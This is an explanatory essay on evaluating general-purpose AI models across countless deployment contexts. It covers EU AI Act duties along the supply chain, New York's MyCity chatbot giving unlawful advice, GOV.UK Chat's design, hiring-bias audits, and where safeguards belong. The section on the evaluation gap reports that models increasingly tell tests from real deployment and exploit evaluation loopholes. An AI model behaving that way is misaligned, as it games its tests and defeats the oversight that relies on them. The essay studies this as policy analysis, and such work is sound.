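# Assessing general-purpose AI when its uses are too many to examine one by one

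## General-purpose models and the contexts in which they are used

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that other organisations can build into many different products. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The organisation that trains such a model, its developer, begins with self-supervision, in which the model predicts hidden words in a very large body of text and its predictions are checked against the original. The developer does not have to choose any other task for this training. The finished model can draft a contract, debug a program or summarise a patient's notes, and its developer will often not know which of these a given customer wants it to do.

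Many methods for assessing AI date from before general-purpose models, when a developer built a system to do one job and could test it on that job.

### From the developer to the person affected

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a fairly complete example of how a general-purpose model reaches people who never chose to use it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 until the summer of 2024, when it moved to GPT-4, according to testimony by the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). City staff and outside contractors built the chatbot, using Microsoft's cloud platform, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city released it in the autumn of 2023 so that business owners could check local rules.

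The EU AI Act does not apply to a New York city office, but its terms, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, fit the case. OpenAI is the model's provider. An organisation that builds a model into a system is a downstream provider, and one that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer. The city was both. In private business these are often separate firms. For example, a software company builds a CV screener on another company's model and sells it to an employer, who deploys it. Work on a model before anyone has decided its uses is called upstream, and work on a particular product or use is called downstream.

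The user, at the end of the chain, was a restaurant owner who typed in a question. The bot's answers, if followed, would have led businesses to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and it suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy. The waiters and tenants who stood to lose had no part in the conversation. Fraser told the council that the city had checked every time someone asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few errors beyond the reported ones. That may be so, but a log of questions doesn't show whether a landlord later refused a tenant. The city took the bot down in February 2026.

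Strictly speaking, the chatbot gave the wrong answers, not GPT-4, which is the model inside it. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction, stating that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

How much those components can add is visible in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services. The official record of its 2025 pilot, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, names the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the government did not train or alter. Around it the team built a good deal:

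- A filter rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number.
- The model sorts the question into a category, which decides how the system will respond.
- A search runs over about 100,000 government pages, cut into some 700,000 passages, and the model writes an answer from the passages it retrieves.
- A further pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user sees only what gets through, with links to the source pages.

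The same model can be used in quite different systems. GOV.UK Chat uses the language model that also powers Anthropic's Claude chatbot, according to the government's help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). But someone who asks Claude a tax question directly does so without the government's page index or its filters. A system can also change models. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the project began in 2023 on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. The 90% accuracy that GOV.UK Chat's makers have reported from tests therefore applies to the whole system and could not be inferred from a test of Claude alone.

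The deployment context consists of the task, the users, the people affected, the institution, and any safeguards around the system in operation. This context has already changed once for GOV.UK Chat. The pilot admitted at most 2,000 people for four weeks, and in May 2026 the government launched the tool in its public app, as the Government Digital Service announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

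### How a single-purpose system is assessed

Employers use the older kind of CV screener to decide whom to interview. Its developer collects past applications whose outcomes are known and trains the software on most of them. The developer then tests the screener on the rest, counting how often its output matches the actual outcome.

New York's child-welfare agency built a tool this way to pick out investigations for a second look. It trained the tool on about 142,026 observations from cases closed between April 2014 and April 2016, then tested it on 53,477 from the following year, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024). The agency decided in advance that the tool would predict whether an investigator would substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months.

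A test for discrimination can be equally definite. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* rule bars an employer from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. For each group the auditor computes a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool puts forward, and then an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

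In the city's worked example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979. It selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. A second auditor with the same records would get the same numbers.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies three properties that make tests like these possible. The test is targeted because the evaluator measures the system's success at a defined objective. It is well scoped because the evaluator knows what inputs the system will receive and can cover them. It is reproducible because different evaluators with the same inputs and metrics can confirm each other's results.

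Single-purpose assessment isn't automatically good either. A Stanford study of 4 million job applications found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in the aggregate while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles, as HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports. But an auditor who missed this could go back and repeat the calculations for each role, because the task and the records are still there.

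### What is lost when the task is open

A general-purpose model has no specific task to be assessed against. Its developer trained it to predict text, which is not what customers want it for, so doing well at prediction is weak evidence that it will do well at the tasks they care about. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, usually with sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these scores and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the test questions seldom resemble the work people give the models.

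The loss of a defined scope is harder to repair. A CV screener receives CVs, but a general-purpose model receives whatever anyone types, uploads or says to it, so no evaluator can define the range of inputs and then cover it. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator who looks only at the model leaves out the users, the institution's habits and the purpose of the work, all of which affect whether an output does damage. They call this mistake the "framing trap", an existing term, and consider it largely unavoidable for anyone who evaluates the model alone.

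Evaluation results are harder to reproduce because downstream firms fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or write their own standing instructions for it. A model tested in one firm's configuration may therefore behave differently in another's, even on what looks like the same task.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time it is asked. *Businesses are being told to break the law*, HackerNoon's repost of The Markup's original story on the New York chatbot, reports that one reporter asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and got the correct answer, yes. Ten colleagues then asked the same question and all got no. A tester who stopped after the first reply would have missed the error. Researchers now plan for this by repeating tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of CV screening by four language models, ran each of 210 CVs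 through each model 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in all, even though the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was zero.

Assessment results also go out of date. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 paired job postings to each of 14 language models released over three years and asked whether to call the candidate, yes or no. The direction of the racial bias reversed between earlier and later generations of models. An employer whose vendor had switched to a newer model without notice could not have used the old audit to predict even which group the new model would disadvantage.

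These hiring studies also show that the contrast is not absolute. Once someone gives a general-purpose model a single job, evaluators again have a target to test it against. *Can AI Judge You?* used the standard that a CV with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats the screener as a measuring instrument and tests it on pairs of CVs for which the right choice is known. The inputs are also bounded again, since they are CVs and job descriptions. Stability between runs or model versions is harder to restore. Both the target and the bounded inputs depend on someone specifying the job, which the model's developer has not done.

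### One wrong answer in three places

Suppose a model writes that a four-year-old should take 50 millilitres of a medicine when the right dose is 5. In a children's story, an editor may want to change the figure, but probably nobody will measure out a dose from it. In a legal claim against a pharmacy, the error could ruin the argument and embarrass the lawyer, though the other side has every reason to check the figure and there is time to withdraw it. A parent who asked for the dose in the middle of the night may give it to the child without checking. The same query is less dangerous in a hospital system where a pharmacist confirms every order.

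A model-level evaluation, which tests the model apart from any deployment, would record the same error whatever the context, but it cannot show how serious the error would be there.

The kind of harm varies from use to use, as does its size. Wang and colleagues note that children's stories raise questions about age suitability and creative rights, legal drafts may contain invented facts or leak client information, and computer code may have security holes. Someone checking for one of these problems would have little reason to notice the others.

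Safety engineers have long started from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and traced it back to the faults that might cause it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump. It also describes the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot moves among frail people who may act unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the person most at risk is likely to be a maintenance worker, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance begins.

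Engineers sometimes try to analyse a part before they know where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a flat electric motor, which a car maker might fit at every wheel, only on the rear axle, or in some mixture of the two. Covering all the layouts was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

The same paper observes that traditional engineering may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to talk a language model past its safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of trials. It argues that whether this comparison is damning depends on the context of use.

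### Intended purpose

Product-safety law rests on a similar idea. A ladder's maker can show that it holds a person of a certain weight when it leans against a wall, but cannot show that it is safe for every use. If a buyer lays it across a stream as a bridge, the tests no longer apply. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, follow the EU's template for product law, the New Legislative Framework. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the law sets essential requirements, that standards bodies and industry experts work out the technical detail, and that the provider must state the product's intended purpose in its instructions.

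The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Several other definitions depend on this one. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that falls outside that purpose but may result from ordinary human behaviour. A later change to a system can count as a "substantial modification" because it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, an AI system fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

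Terms such as "performance" and "misuse" are hard to apply to a model that has no specific purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model covers the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, but it specifies no use against which to judge either term. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, wrote that the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems, and reported that some of their providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by ruling out high-risk uses in their usage policies.

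The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts. They also concern systems, which come with instructions and sales pages, while a model on its own may have neither. Under the guidelines, a system offered for everything would have an intended purpose, but that purpose would be a long list of uses, and testing the system for hiring would still not show how it would do on a test for credit.

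## The argument that there are too many contexts to assess

If a developer cannot test its model for every use, it may seem better to make the model safe once and let that cover everything else. Policy debates often take this reasoning for granted. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. The harm that a general-purpose model does depends on the context in which people use it.
2. Anyone who wants to show that the model is safe by assessing contexts must therefore assess every context in which it could do serious harm.
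3. There are too many such contexts for anyone to assess.
4. So nobody can show that the model is safe by assessing contexts.
5. Therefore developers must secure safety in the model, before anyone knows its uses.

Steps 1 to 4 fit together fairly well, although step 2 is stricter than ordinary safety practice, which doesn't require crash-testing a car on every road. Step 5 doesn't follow from them, because ruling out one way of showing that a model is safe is not a reason to think that another way works. Most of the dispute, though, has been about step 3, and people can mean quite different things by "too many".

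### What "too many" can mean

One version of the argument is that nobody can list the contexts, which is true of detailed contexts but not of broad categories. The AI Act's annexes, for example, list the uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper on testing AI products, works with twelve contexts, including coding, clinical documentation, shopping and legal review. These were chosen for breadth as prompts for analysis and are not a representative sample. A single category can also cover very different uses, as clinical documentation includes both a dermatologist's dictated note and a discharge summary from intensive care.

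The argument can also mean that testing all the contexts would cost too much. Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of test. The CV audit described earlier ran 16,800 automated evaluations, while GOV.UK Chat's pilot needed four weeks and up to 2,000 people to test a single product. The answer also depends on the size of the budget and whose budget it is, since tests can get cheaper and more organisations can share the work.

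The remaining meaning is that nobody can foresee some of the contexts, because they don't exist when the developer releases the model. EU lawmakers accepted this in a recital to the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, which states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or when deployers interact with it. More money would not make these uses foreseeable, but a developer working on the model can't foresee them either, so it can't check that the model's training suits them. Unforeseen uses therefore also count against relying on upstream work, except where a developer can recognise the hazard without knowing the use.

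These problems have different remedies. If there are too many uses to list, assessors can group them and start with the most dangerous. If assessing every use would take too many resources, they can test a sample or divide the work. Neither approach helps with uses that nobody has thought of, so someone has to monitor what happens after release. Making the model itself safe is not the obvious remedy for any of these problems, though it may help with some unforeseen uses.

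### Counting the combinations

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model has 50 uses and 20 kinds of user, works in the EU's 24 official languages, and comes in 5 configurations, such as with or without web search. The number of combinations is

$$50 \times 20 \times 24 \times 5 = 120{,}000$$

Running a pilot as long as GOV.UK Chat's for each context, one after another, would take more than 9,000 years. Distinguishing contexts by one more yes-or-no feature, such as whether the system can send email, would double the number of contexts.

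The multiplication is correct, but most of the combinations are not separate problems. If a model has learned the wrong notice period for evicting a tenant, it will probably give that figure to landlords, tenants and paralegals alike, so a tester needs to find the error only once.

How much this reduces the number of tests depends on how many of the four factors must combine to cause a failure. If each failure comes from one factor alone, such as a language that the model writes badly whatever the task, 50 tests are enough, because each can try a new use with a new user group, language and configuration, repeating the shorter lists as needed. If failures come from pairs of factors, such as legal advice in Maltese, uses and languages alone require 50 × 24 = 1,200 tests, but a tester who arranges them carefully can cover all the other pairs of factors in the same tests.

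| Factors needed to produce a failure | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any answer in Maltese | 50 |
| Two | Legal advice in Maltese | 1,200 |
| Three | Legal advice in Maltese to teenagers | 24,000 |
| Four | The same, but only without web search | 120,000 |

A tester who knew that failures never involved more than two factors could therefore run 1% of the full number of tests and miss no failures, but nobody knows this to be true of a language model. The figures also hold only if a failure appears every time someone tests for it, and New York's chatbot answered the housing-voucher question correctly for one reporter before getting it wrong for ten.

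The count also understates the task in one way. It assumes five configurations, but every customer can make its own, and Wang and colleagues warn that a test of a few can be a poor guide to the rest. The figure of 120,000 is therefore not a measurement of the real task, which could be much smaller or much larger depending on how widely the failures are shared.

### One premise, two conclusions

In 2022 and 2023 the EU had to decide what its AI Act would require of general-purpose models. Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that the models had too many uses for a developer to examine one by one, but they drew opposite conclusions.

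The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 tied most duties to high-risk uses. A model without a set use could fall outside them, as Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, pointed out. The member states' governments, meeting as the Council, adopted a different text in December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contained three new articles:

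- Article 4a made general-purpose AI systems subject to a set of rules of their own, whether or not a customer would go on to fine-tune the model.
- Article 4b applied the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as one. For this purpose, "intended purpose" was to mean possible use. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to adapt the requirements.
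- Article 4c exempted a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to do so in good faith, and the exemption failed if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to act against it.

Once the wording changed from "intended" to "possible", the developer's duty covered every high-risk use that anyone might make of the system. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that the provider of ChatGPT would then have to analyse the risks to health, safety and all fundamental rights for each possible application in each high-risk category, and test performance and security for all of them. To them, this seemed to "border on the impossible", with "too many scenarios to contemplate". The analysis would also be guesswork, because the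 right precautions often depend on a deployment that does not exist yet, and much of the effort would be wasted on products that nobody ends up building.

Hacker and colleagues concluded that most duties should fall on deployers and users. In their example, an employer that uses a model to score résumés for hiring would carry the high-risk duties for that use. This is a good answer to step 3. One developer may have too many contexts to assess, but each deployer has only its own, and nobody has to assess a product that never launches.

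In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) also started from the breadth of uses, and wanted more duties on developers. They wrote that applying the law only once somebody put a model to a high-risk use would be "too late", because biases and privacy violations in the training data would by then have spread into a great many applications. They considered the risks "simply impossible to predict". They proposed a separate "general-risk" category for these models, with duties suited to them, and regular monitoring for systemic risks, modelled on the EU's law for very large online platforms.

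Kak and colleagues made a similar argument in a policy brief that the AI Now Institute published with more than 50 individual and institutional signatories. They accepted that it may be difficult for anyone to imagine all the uses of a model and assess the risk of each, and they saw this as a reason to regulate during development, when a developer can deal with risks common to many uses.

Hacker and colleagues were mostly thinking of harm in a particular decision, such as a refusal of credit, while their opponents were mostly thinking of flaws in the model's data and design. A bank can find out how its staff use a credit summary but cannot inspect the developer's training data, while the developer can inspect the data but cannot find out how the bank's staff use the summary. The duty should fall on whoever can find and fix the cause of the harm, which is hard to tell from the number of contexts.

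The positions overlapped more than their conclusions suggest. Hacker and colleagues made an exception for discrimination, which they wanted developers to reduce at its source in the data. Kak and colleagues wanted downstream firms to be responsible for the specific contexts where they applied a model. Helberger and Diakopoulos warned that treating every generative system as high-risk could lead to serious over-regulation.

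Hacker and colleagues expected the opt-out to be useless, because the developer of a versatile model would know that somebody was likely to use it for at least one high-risk purpose and so could not exclude all such uses in good faith. Helberger and Diakopoulos, by contrast, thought the opt-out would leave developers with almost no incentive to work on safety. Kak and colleagues called it a "dangerous loophole" that would shift liability onto firms without the resources or access to deal with the risks. The opt-out never became law, so regulators never had to decide how strictly to interpret "good faith".

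Much of industry wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. In September 2022 the software association BSA (2022) led ten trade associations in a statement that the proposals would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. BusinessEurope, a European employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach. A year later about 15 associations asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare the "building blocks", according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). BSA's members include leading AI companies, which stood to gain from an exemption. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms that buy access to those companies' models, opposed the exclusion in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*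 and called for balanced duties along the supply chain.

Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) explains why neither a model's developer nor its deployer could meet all the requirements alone. In its hypothetical case, company A fine-tunes company B's model to summarise writing samples from job applicants. A cannot document training data it has never seen, and B cannot test accuracy for A's purpose or design suitable human oversight because it does not know what A is doing with the model. Mozilla would have B meet every requirement it can and give A the information it needs, while A tests the system under near-real conditions and oversees its use. Hacker and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with their own proposal, particularly for small deployers. They wanted the law to compel developers to cooperate, with court orders to protect trade secrets, as in American pre-trial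 discovery.

### How the final Act split the duties

The European Parliament preferred to set requirements for foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models, in the text of the law itself, before anyone had built them into a system. The Council of the EU set this out in a 2023 paper next to its own approach, which left the details to the Commission. The final Act of 2024 regulates both the models and the systems that firms build on them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, traces the duties along the chain:

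- The developer of a general-purpose model documents how it built and tested the model, and informs firms that build on it about the model's limitations.
- A firm that builds the model into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, carries out risk management and a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) for that system.
- A deployer of a high-risk system arranges human oversight, monitors performance and keeps logs for at least six months. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

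Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, which are triggered when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, under Article 55 as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

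Under this arrangement, no single organisation has to examine every possible high-risk use. The developer deals with the model and, if the model is powerful enough, with EU-wide risks, while each system's provider deals with a known use. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*.

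That is close to what Mozilla had asked for. Its weakness is that a downstream firm's assessment depends heavily on the quality of the documents it receives from upstream. Teichmann adds that it remains unclear how much fine-tuning a firm can do before it becomes the provider of a new model, which a start-up adapting a model for legal advice would need to know.

### The missing premise

Even if step 3 is true in every sense, the inference to step 5 has a problem. If step 1 is right and harm depends on context, making the model safe does not settle whether a use is safe. A wrong dose, for example, can be harmless in a story but deadly when someone is treating a child. If harm does not depend on context, assessors could learn about all the contexts from one well-chosen one and would not need to assess the rest. Either way, the number of contexts is no reason to rely on the model.

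A defender could reply that harm depends partly on the model and partly on the context. That is surely right, but it supports only the smaller conclusion that developers should deal with the part that comes from the model, and somebody still has to deal with the part that comes from the context.

To reach its full conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that safety secured upstream carries over to untested uses. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of assumption "situation-generalization". The paper considers an obvious defence of it, which is that we can judge a model the way we judge a car. People can tell from a few tests that a car is safe to drive because it will behave similarly in many other situations.

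The paper rejects the comparison for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Engineers know how speed, weight and a wet road affect braking distance, so they can estimate it for conditions between the ones they tested. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's behaviour will change when a company rewrites its instructions or connects it to a payroll system.

The premise is also somewhat circular. To show that a model's safety carries over, researchers need evidence from the situations in which people might realistically deploy it and it might cause harm. The same paper observes that neither condition rules out many situations. The argument therefore requires a good deal of the context assessment that it treats as hopeless.

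Some writers almost entirely reject the idea that findings from one use of a model apply to another. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that findings about older tools were informative across settings because the task stayed the same. It says findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly, and each deployment "must therefore generate its own evidence". Taken literally, this goes too far. If one police force discovers that a model cannot follow Welsh, another force using the same model doesn't need to establish this again. Experiments can measure how far a model's trained behaviour carries over between settings, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to another.

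Some hazards arise only when a model is built into a product. *The Illusion of Evaluation* gives unauthorised transactions and half-finished workflows as examples. A model with no access to a bank account cannot make an unauthorised payment, so a test of the model alone will not find that failure. The argument is conceptual and holds without incident data.

### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use the "evaluation gap". More than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees from a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report finds that benchmarks do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that AI systems have such varied uses that it is very hard to design tests for every way a system might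 fail.

This also weakens the approach of securing safety in the model, which it may seem to support, because a developer's evidence that its model is safe consists largely of test results. The report makes no policy recommendations.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that part of the gap comes from tests that ignore who is asking and why. A strict diet plan might pass such a test and suit many adults, but be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder.

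AI capabilities are also uneven, or "jagged" as Bengio and colleagues call them, which adds to the problem. When they wrote in February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. An AI system's success at a hard task is therefore weaker evidence that it can do an easy one than a human employee's success would be.

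More tests would narrow these parts of the gap. The report also found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More tests would help less with this problem. If a model can distinguish a simulated hospital from a real one, adding a simulated bank and a simulated school may only show more of how it behaves in tests.

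### Hazards that travel with the model

Findings from one context most plausibly carry over to others when the hazard is an ability. If a model doesn't contain the information needed to make a pathogen, it can't supply it in a school or a laboratory unless someone trains it further or connects it to a source that has it. Such hazards are also serious enough that imperfect protection is worth having. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A safeguard is a weaker guarantee than missing information because a user may find a way around it.

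Private information that a model has memorised is another good candidate for upstream work. Kak and colleagues mention phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A deployer can filter the model's output but does not know what was in its training data. They also claim that harms of this sort, along with hate speech, can be addressed only in the model. This is an overstatement, at least for hate speech, which a deployer can often catch by checking drafts before users see them, much as GOV.UK Chat checks its answers for tone. But each deployer would have to build such a check, and some would not bother. This seems a better reason for upstream work than the number of contexts, because it applies even when every context is known.

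In a few cases the output itself is the harm, whoever asks for it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits providers from marketing systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems intended for something else if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider can comply with most of this without knowing whether its customer is an advertising agency or a school.

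Context still matters for the prohibition on realistic intimate images of identifiable adults, which does not apply if the person shown has given explicit consent. A request does not show whether they have, so providers of systems intended for such images must include a way to collect and demonstrate consent. Consent makes no difference to the other prohibition, on child sexual abuse material, so always refusing to produce it will be right in almost every context, including those that were not tested.

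## Deciding what to secure in the model before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which hazards to deal with in the model itself. Four questions help to sort them:

- Is the harm severe and hard to reverse? If so, waiting for evidence from real use may be a mistake.
- Does the harm depend on an ability of the model? If it does, the developer can test for that ability without knowing who will use it. The ability matters less if people can easily do the same thing without the model.
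- Can the model recognise the harm from what it sees? A model sees the user's words, its instructions and whatever its tools return. If a dangerous request looks just like an innocent one, the model has to answer both or refuse both.
- Could anyone downstream stop it? An employer or an email provider may be better placed to do so than the developer.

The case for building a safeguard into the model is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic, comes from one of the model's abilities, is visible in the request, and is unlikely to be stopped later. Few hazards meet all four conditions, so the developer has to weigh them against each other. If the model can't recognise a catastrophic use, for instance, it might be made to refuse more often than the developer would like, or the developer might offer the ability only to vetted users. If the harm is modest and someone downstream can see it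 better, the developer's main job is to tell them about the model's weaknesses.

| | Phishing emails | Help with biological weapons | Biased hiring | Wrong benefits advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and hard to reverse? | Usually modest for each victim, large in total | Yes, possibly catastrophic | Serious for the applicant | Serious for some claimants, often correctable |
| Depends on an ability? | Only slightly, since people write them too | Yes | No, it comes from associations the model has learned | No, it comes from knowledge the model lacks |
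| Recognisable to the model? | Rarely | Sometimes | Not from a single CV | Rarely |
| Stoppable downstream? | Yes, by email providers | Partly, by suppliers and laboratories | Yes, by the employer | Yes, by the agency |
| Where to act first | Email systems | The model, and access to it | The employer's tests | The agency's system |

### Phishing, and the claim that safety is not a model property

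*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses phishing emails as an example. These emails trick readers into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the reader should click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model that refused to write emails like this would also have to refuse ordinary ones, including marketing.

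Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like this that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. A developer who tries to build safety into the model anyway will get one that helps with some attacks and also refuses harmless requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse at the point where the attack arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which also work against phishing emails written by people.

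Better training would not prevent the misuse in their disinformation example either. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The phishing example depends on the attacker doing part of the work. Someone who asks an AI agent to build the fake login page, write the emails and store the stolen passwords has shown the model nearly the whole scheme. The attacker can hide the purpose by splitting the job between several accounts or models, but that takes more effort. A model's ability to recognise misuse therefore depends partly on how much of a job people give it, and they now hand over much longer jobs than they did when the essay appeared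 in 2024.

A developer can also review an account's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify abuse afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than to have a model judge each query as it arrives. The developer or whoever hosts the model has to do this review, and it doesn't make the model itself safer.

They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. People can always misuse a model, they write, so instead of testing whether misuse is possible, testers should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, which gives defenders time to prepare. They want outside organisations to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look very hard. A developer that found its model useful for hacking, and could not prevent that use, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing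 such a model.

### Biological weapons, and the reply

One published reply to the essay agrees with many of its points but argues that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model. Other measures belong in the system or the place of use, and a blanket rule against either kind would not help anyone choose between them.

This is a weaker sense of "property" than the one Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so both sides can be right. Manufacturers fit child-resistant caps to medicine bottles because they can't visit every home, even though a cap doesn't make a home safe for a toddler and examining the cap wouldn't show whether the home is safe.

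Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in work on the model. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, and they treat memorised copyrighted text as another exception. They originally listed non-consensual sexual images too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether someone consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because that burdens users much less than blocking all emails would. The model can therefore be the right place for a safeguard even when it can't detect the harm, provided that the harm is bad enough and the refusals burden users little enough.

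Biological weapons are a harder case. The essay says that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that an attacker's real difficulties are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most of the attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a developer could be sure that its model wouldn't help only if the model refused all bioengineering. But a developer doesn't need to be sure, because a model that refused only the most dangerous requests, such as how to make a known pathogen spread more easily, would make an attack harder and still be useful to most biologists. The suggestion that models add little to what is already on the internet is also less convincing now, since by 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

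Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that helps identify who else could stop such an attack. It begins with a malicious intention and a biological idea. The attacker turns the idea into data, such as a pathogen's genome, then into a live organism, and finally grows, tests and releases it. Someone who has the genome still needs materials, equipment and skill, so governments can intervene by screening orders for biological materials, licensing researchers and enforcing security in laboratories.

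AI could weaken these barriers. A model might combine the literature review and the experimental design into one step, or find a route that uses only uncontrolled materials. It could also make the process faster and cheaper. Wang and colleagues expect physical barriers to hold if models mainly spread information and save time. Such models would do much more to weaken a policy of cutting sensitive methods from published papers.

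Suppliers and laboratories outside the AI industry could stop some attacks, but they do not deploy the model and may never learn that a customer had help from AI. Because the harm is so severe, the partial protection they offer is a poor reason not to secure the model itself.

### Hiring and benefits advice

Biased hiring seriously harms applicants, and most of them will never find out. The bias rarely shows in a single decision. When a model rejects a Black applicant, nothing in the CV reveals that it would have accepted the same CV with a white-sounding name. Finding the pattern takes a comparison of many decisions, which an employer can make by calculating selection rates, as New York's bias audit requires. Training the model to refuse would help little, because it couldn't identify which of its own rankings were biased.

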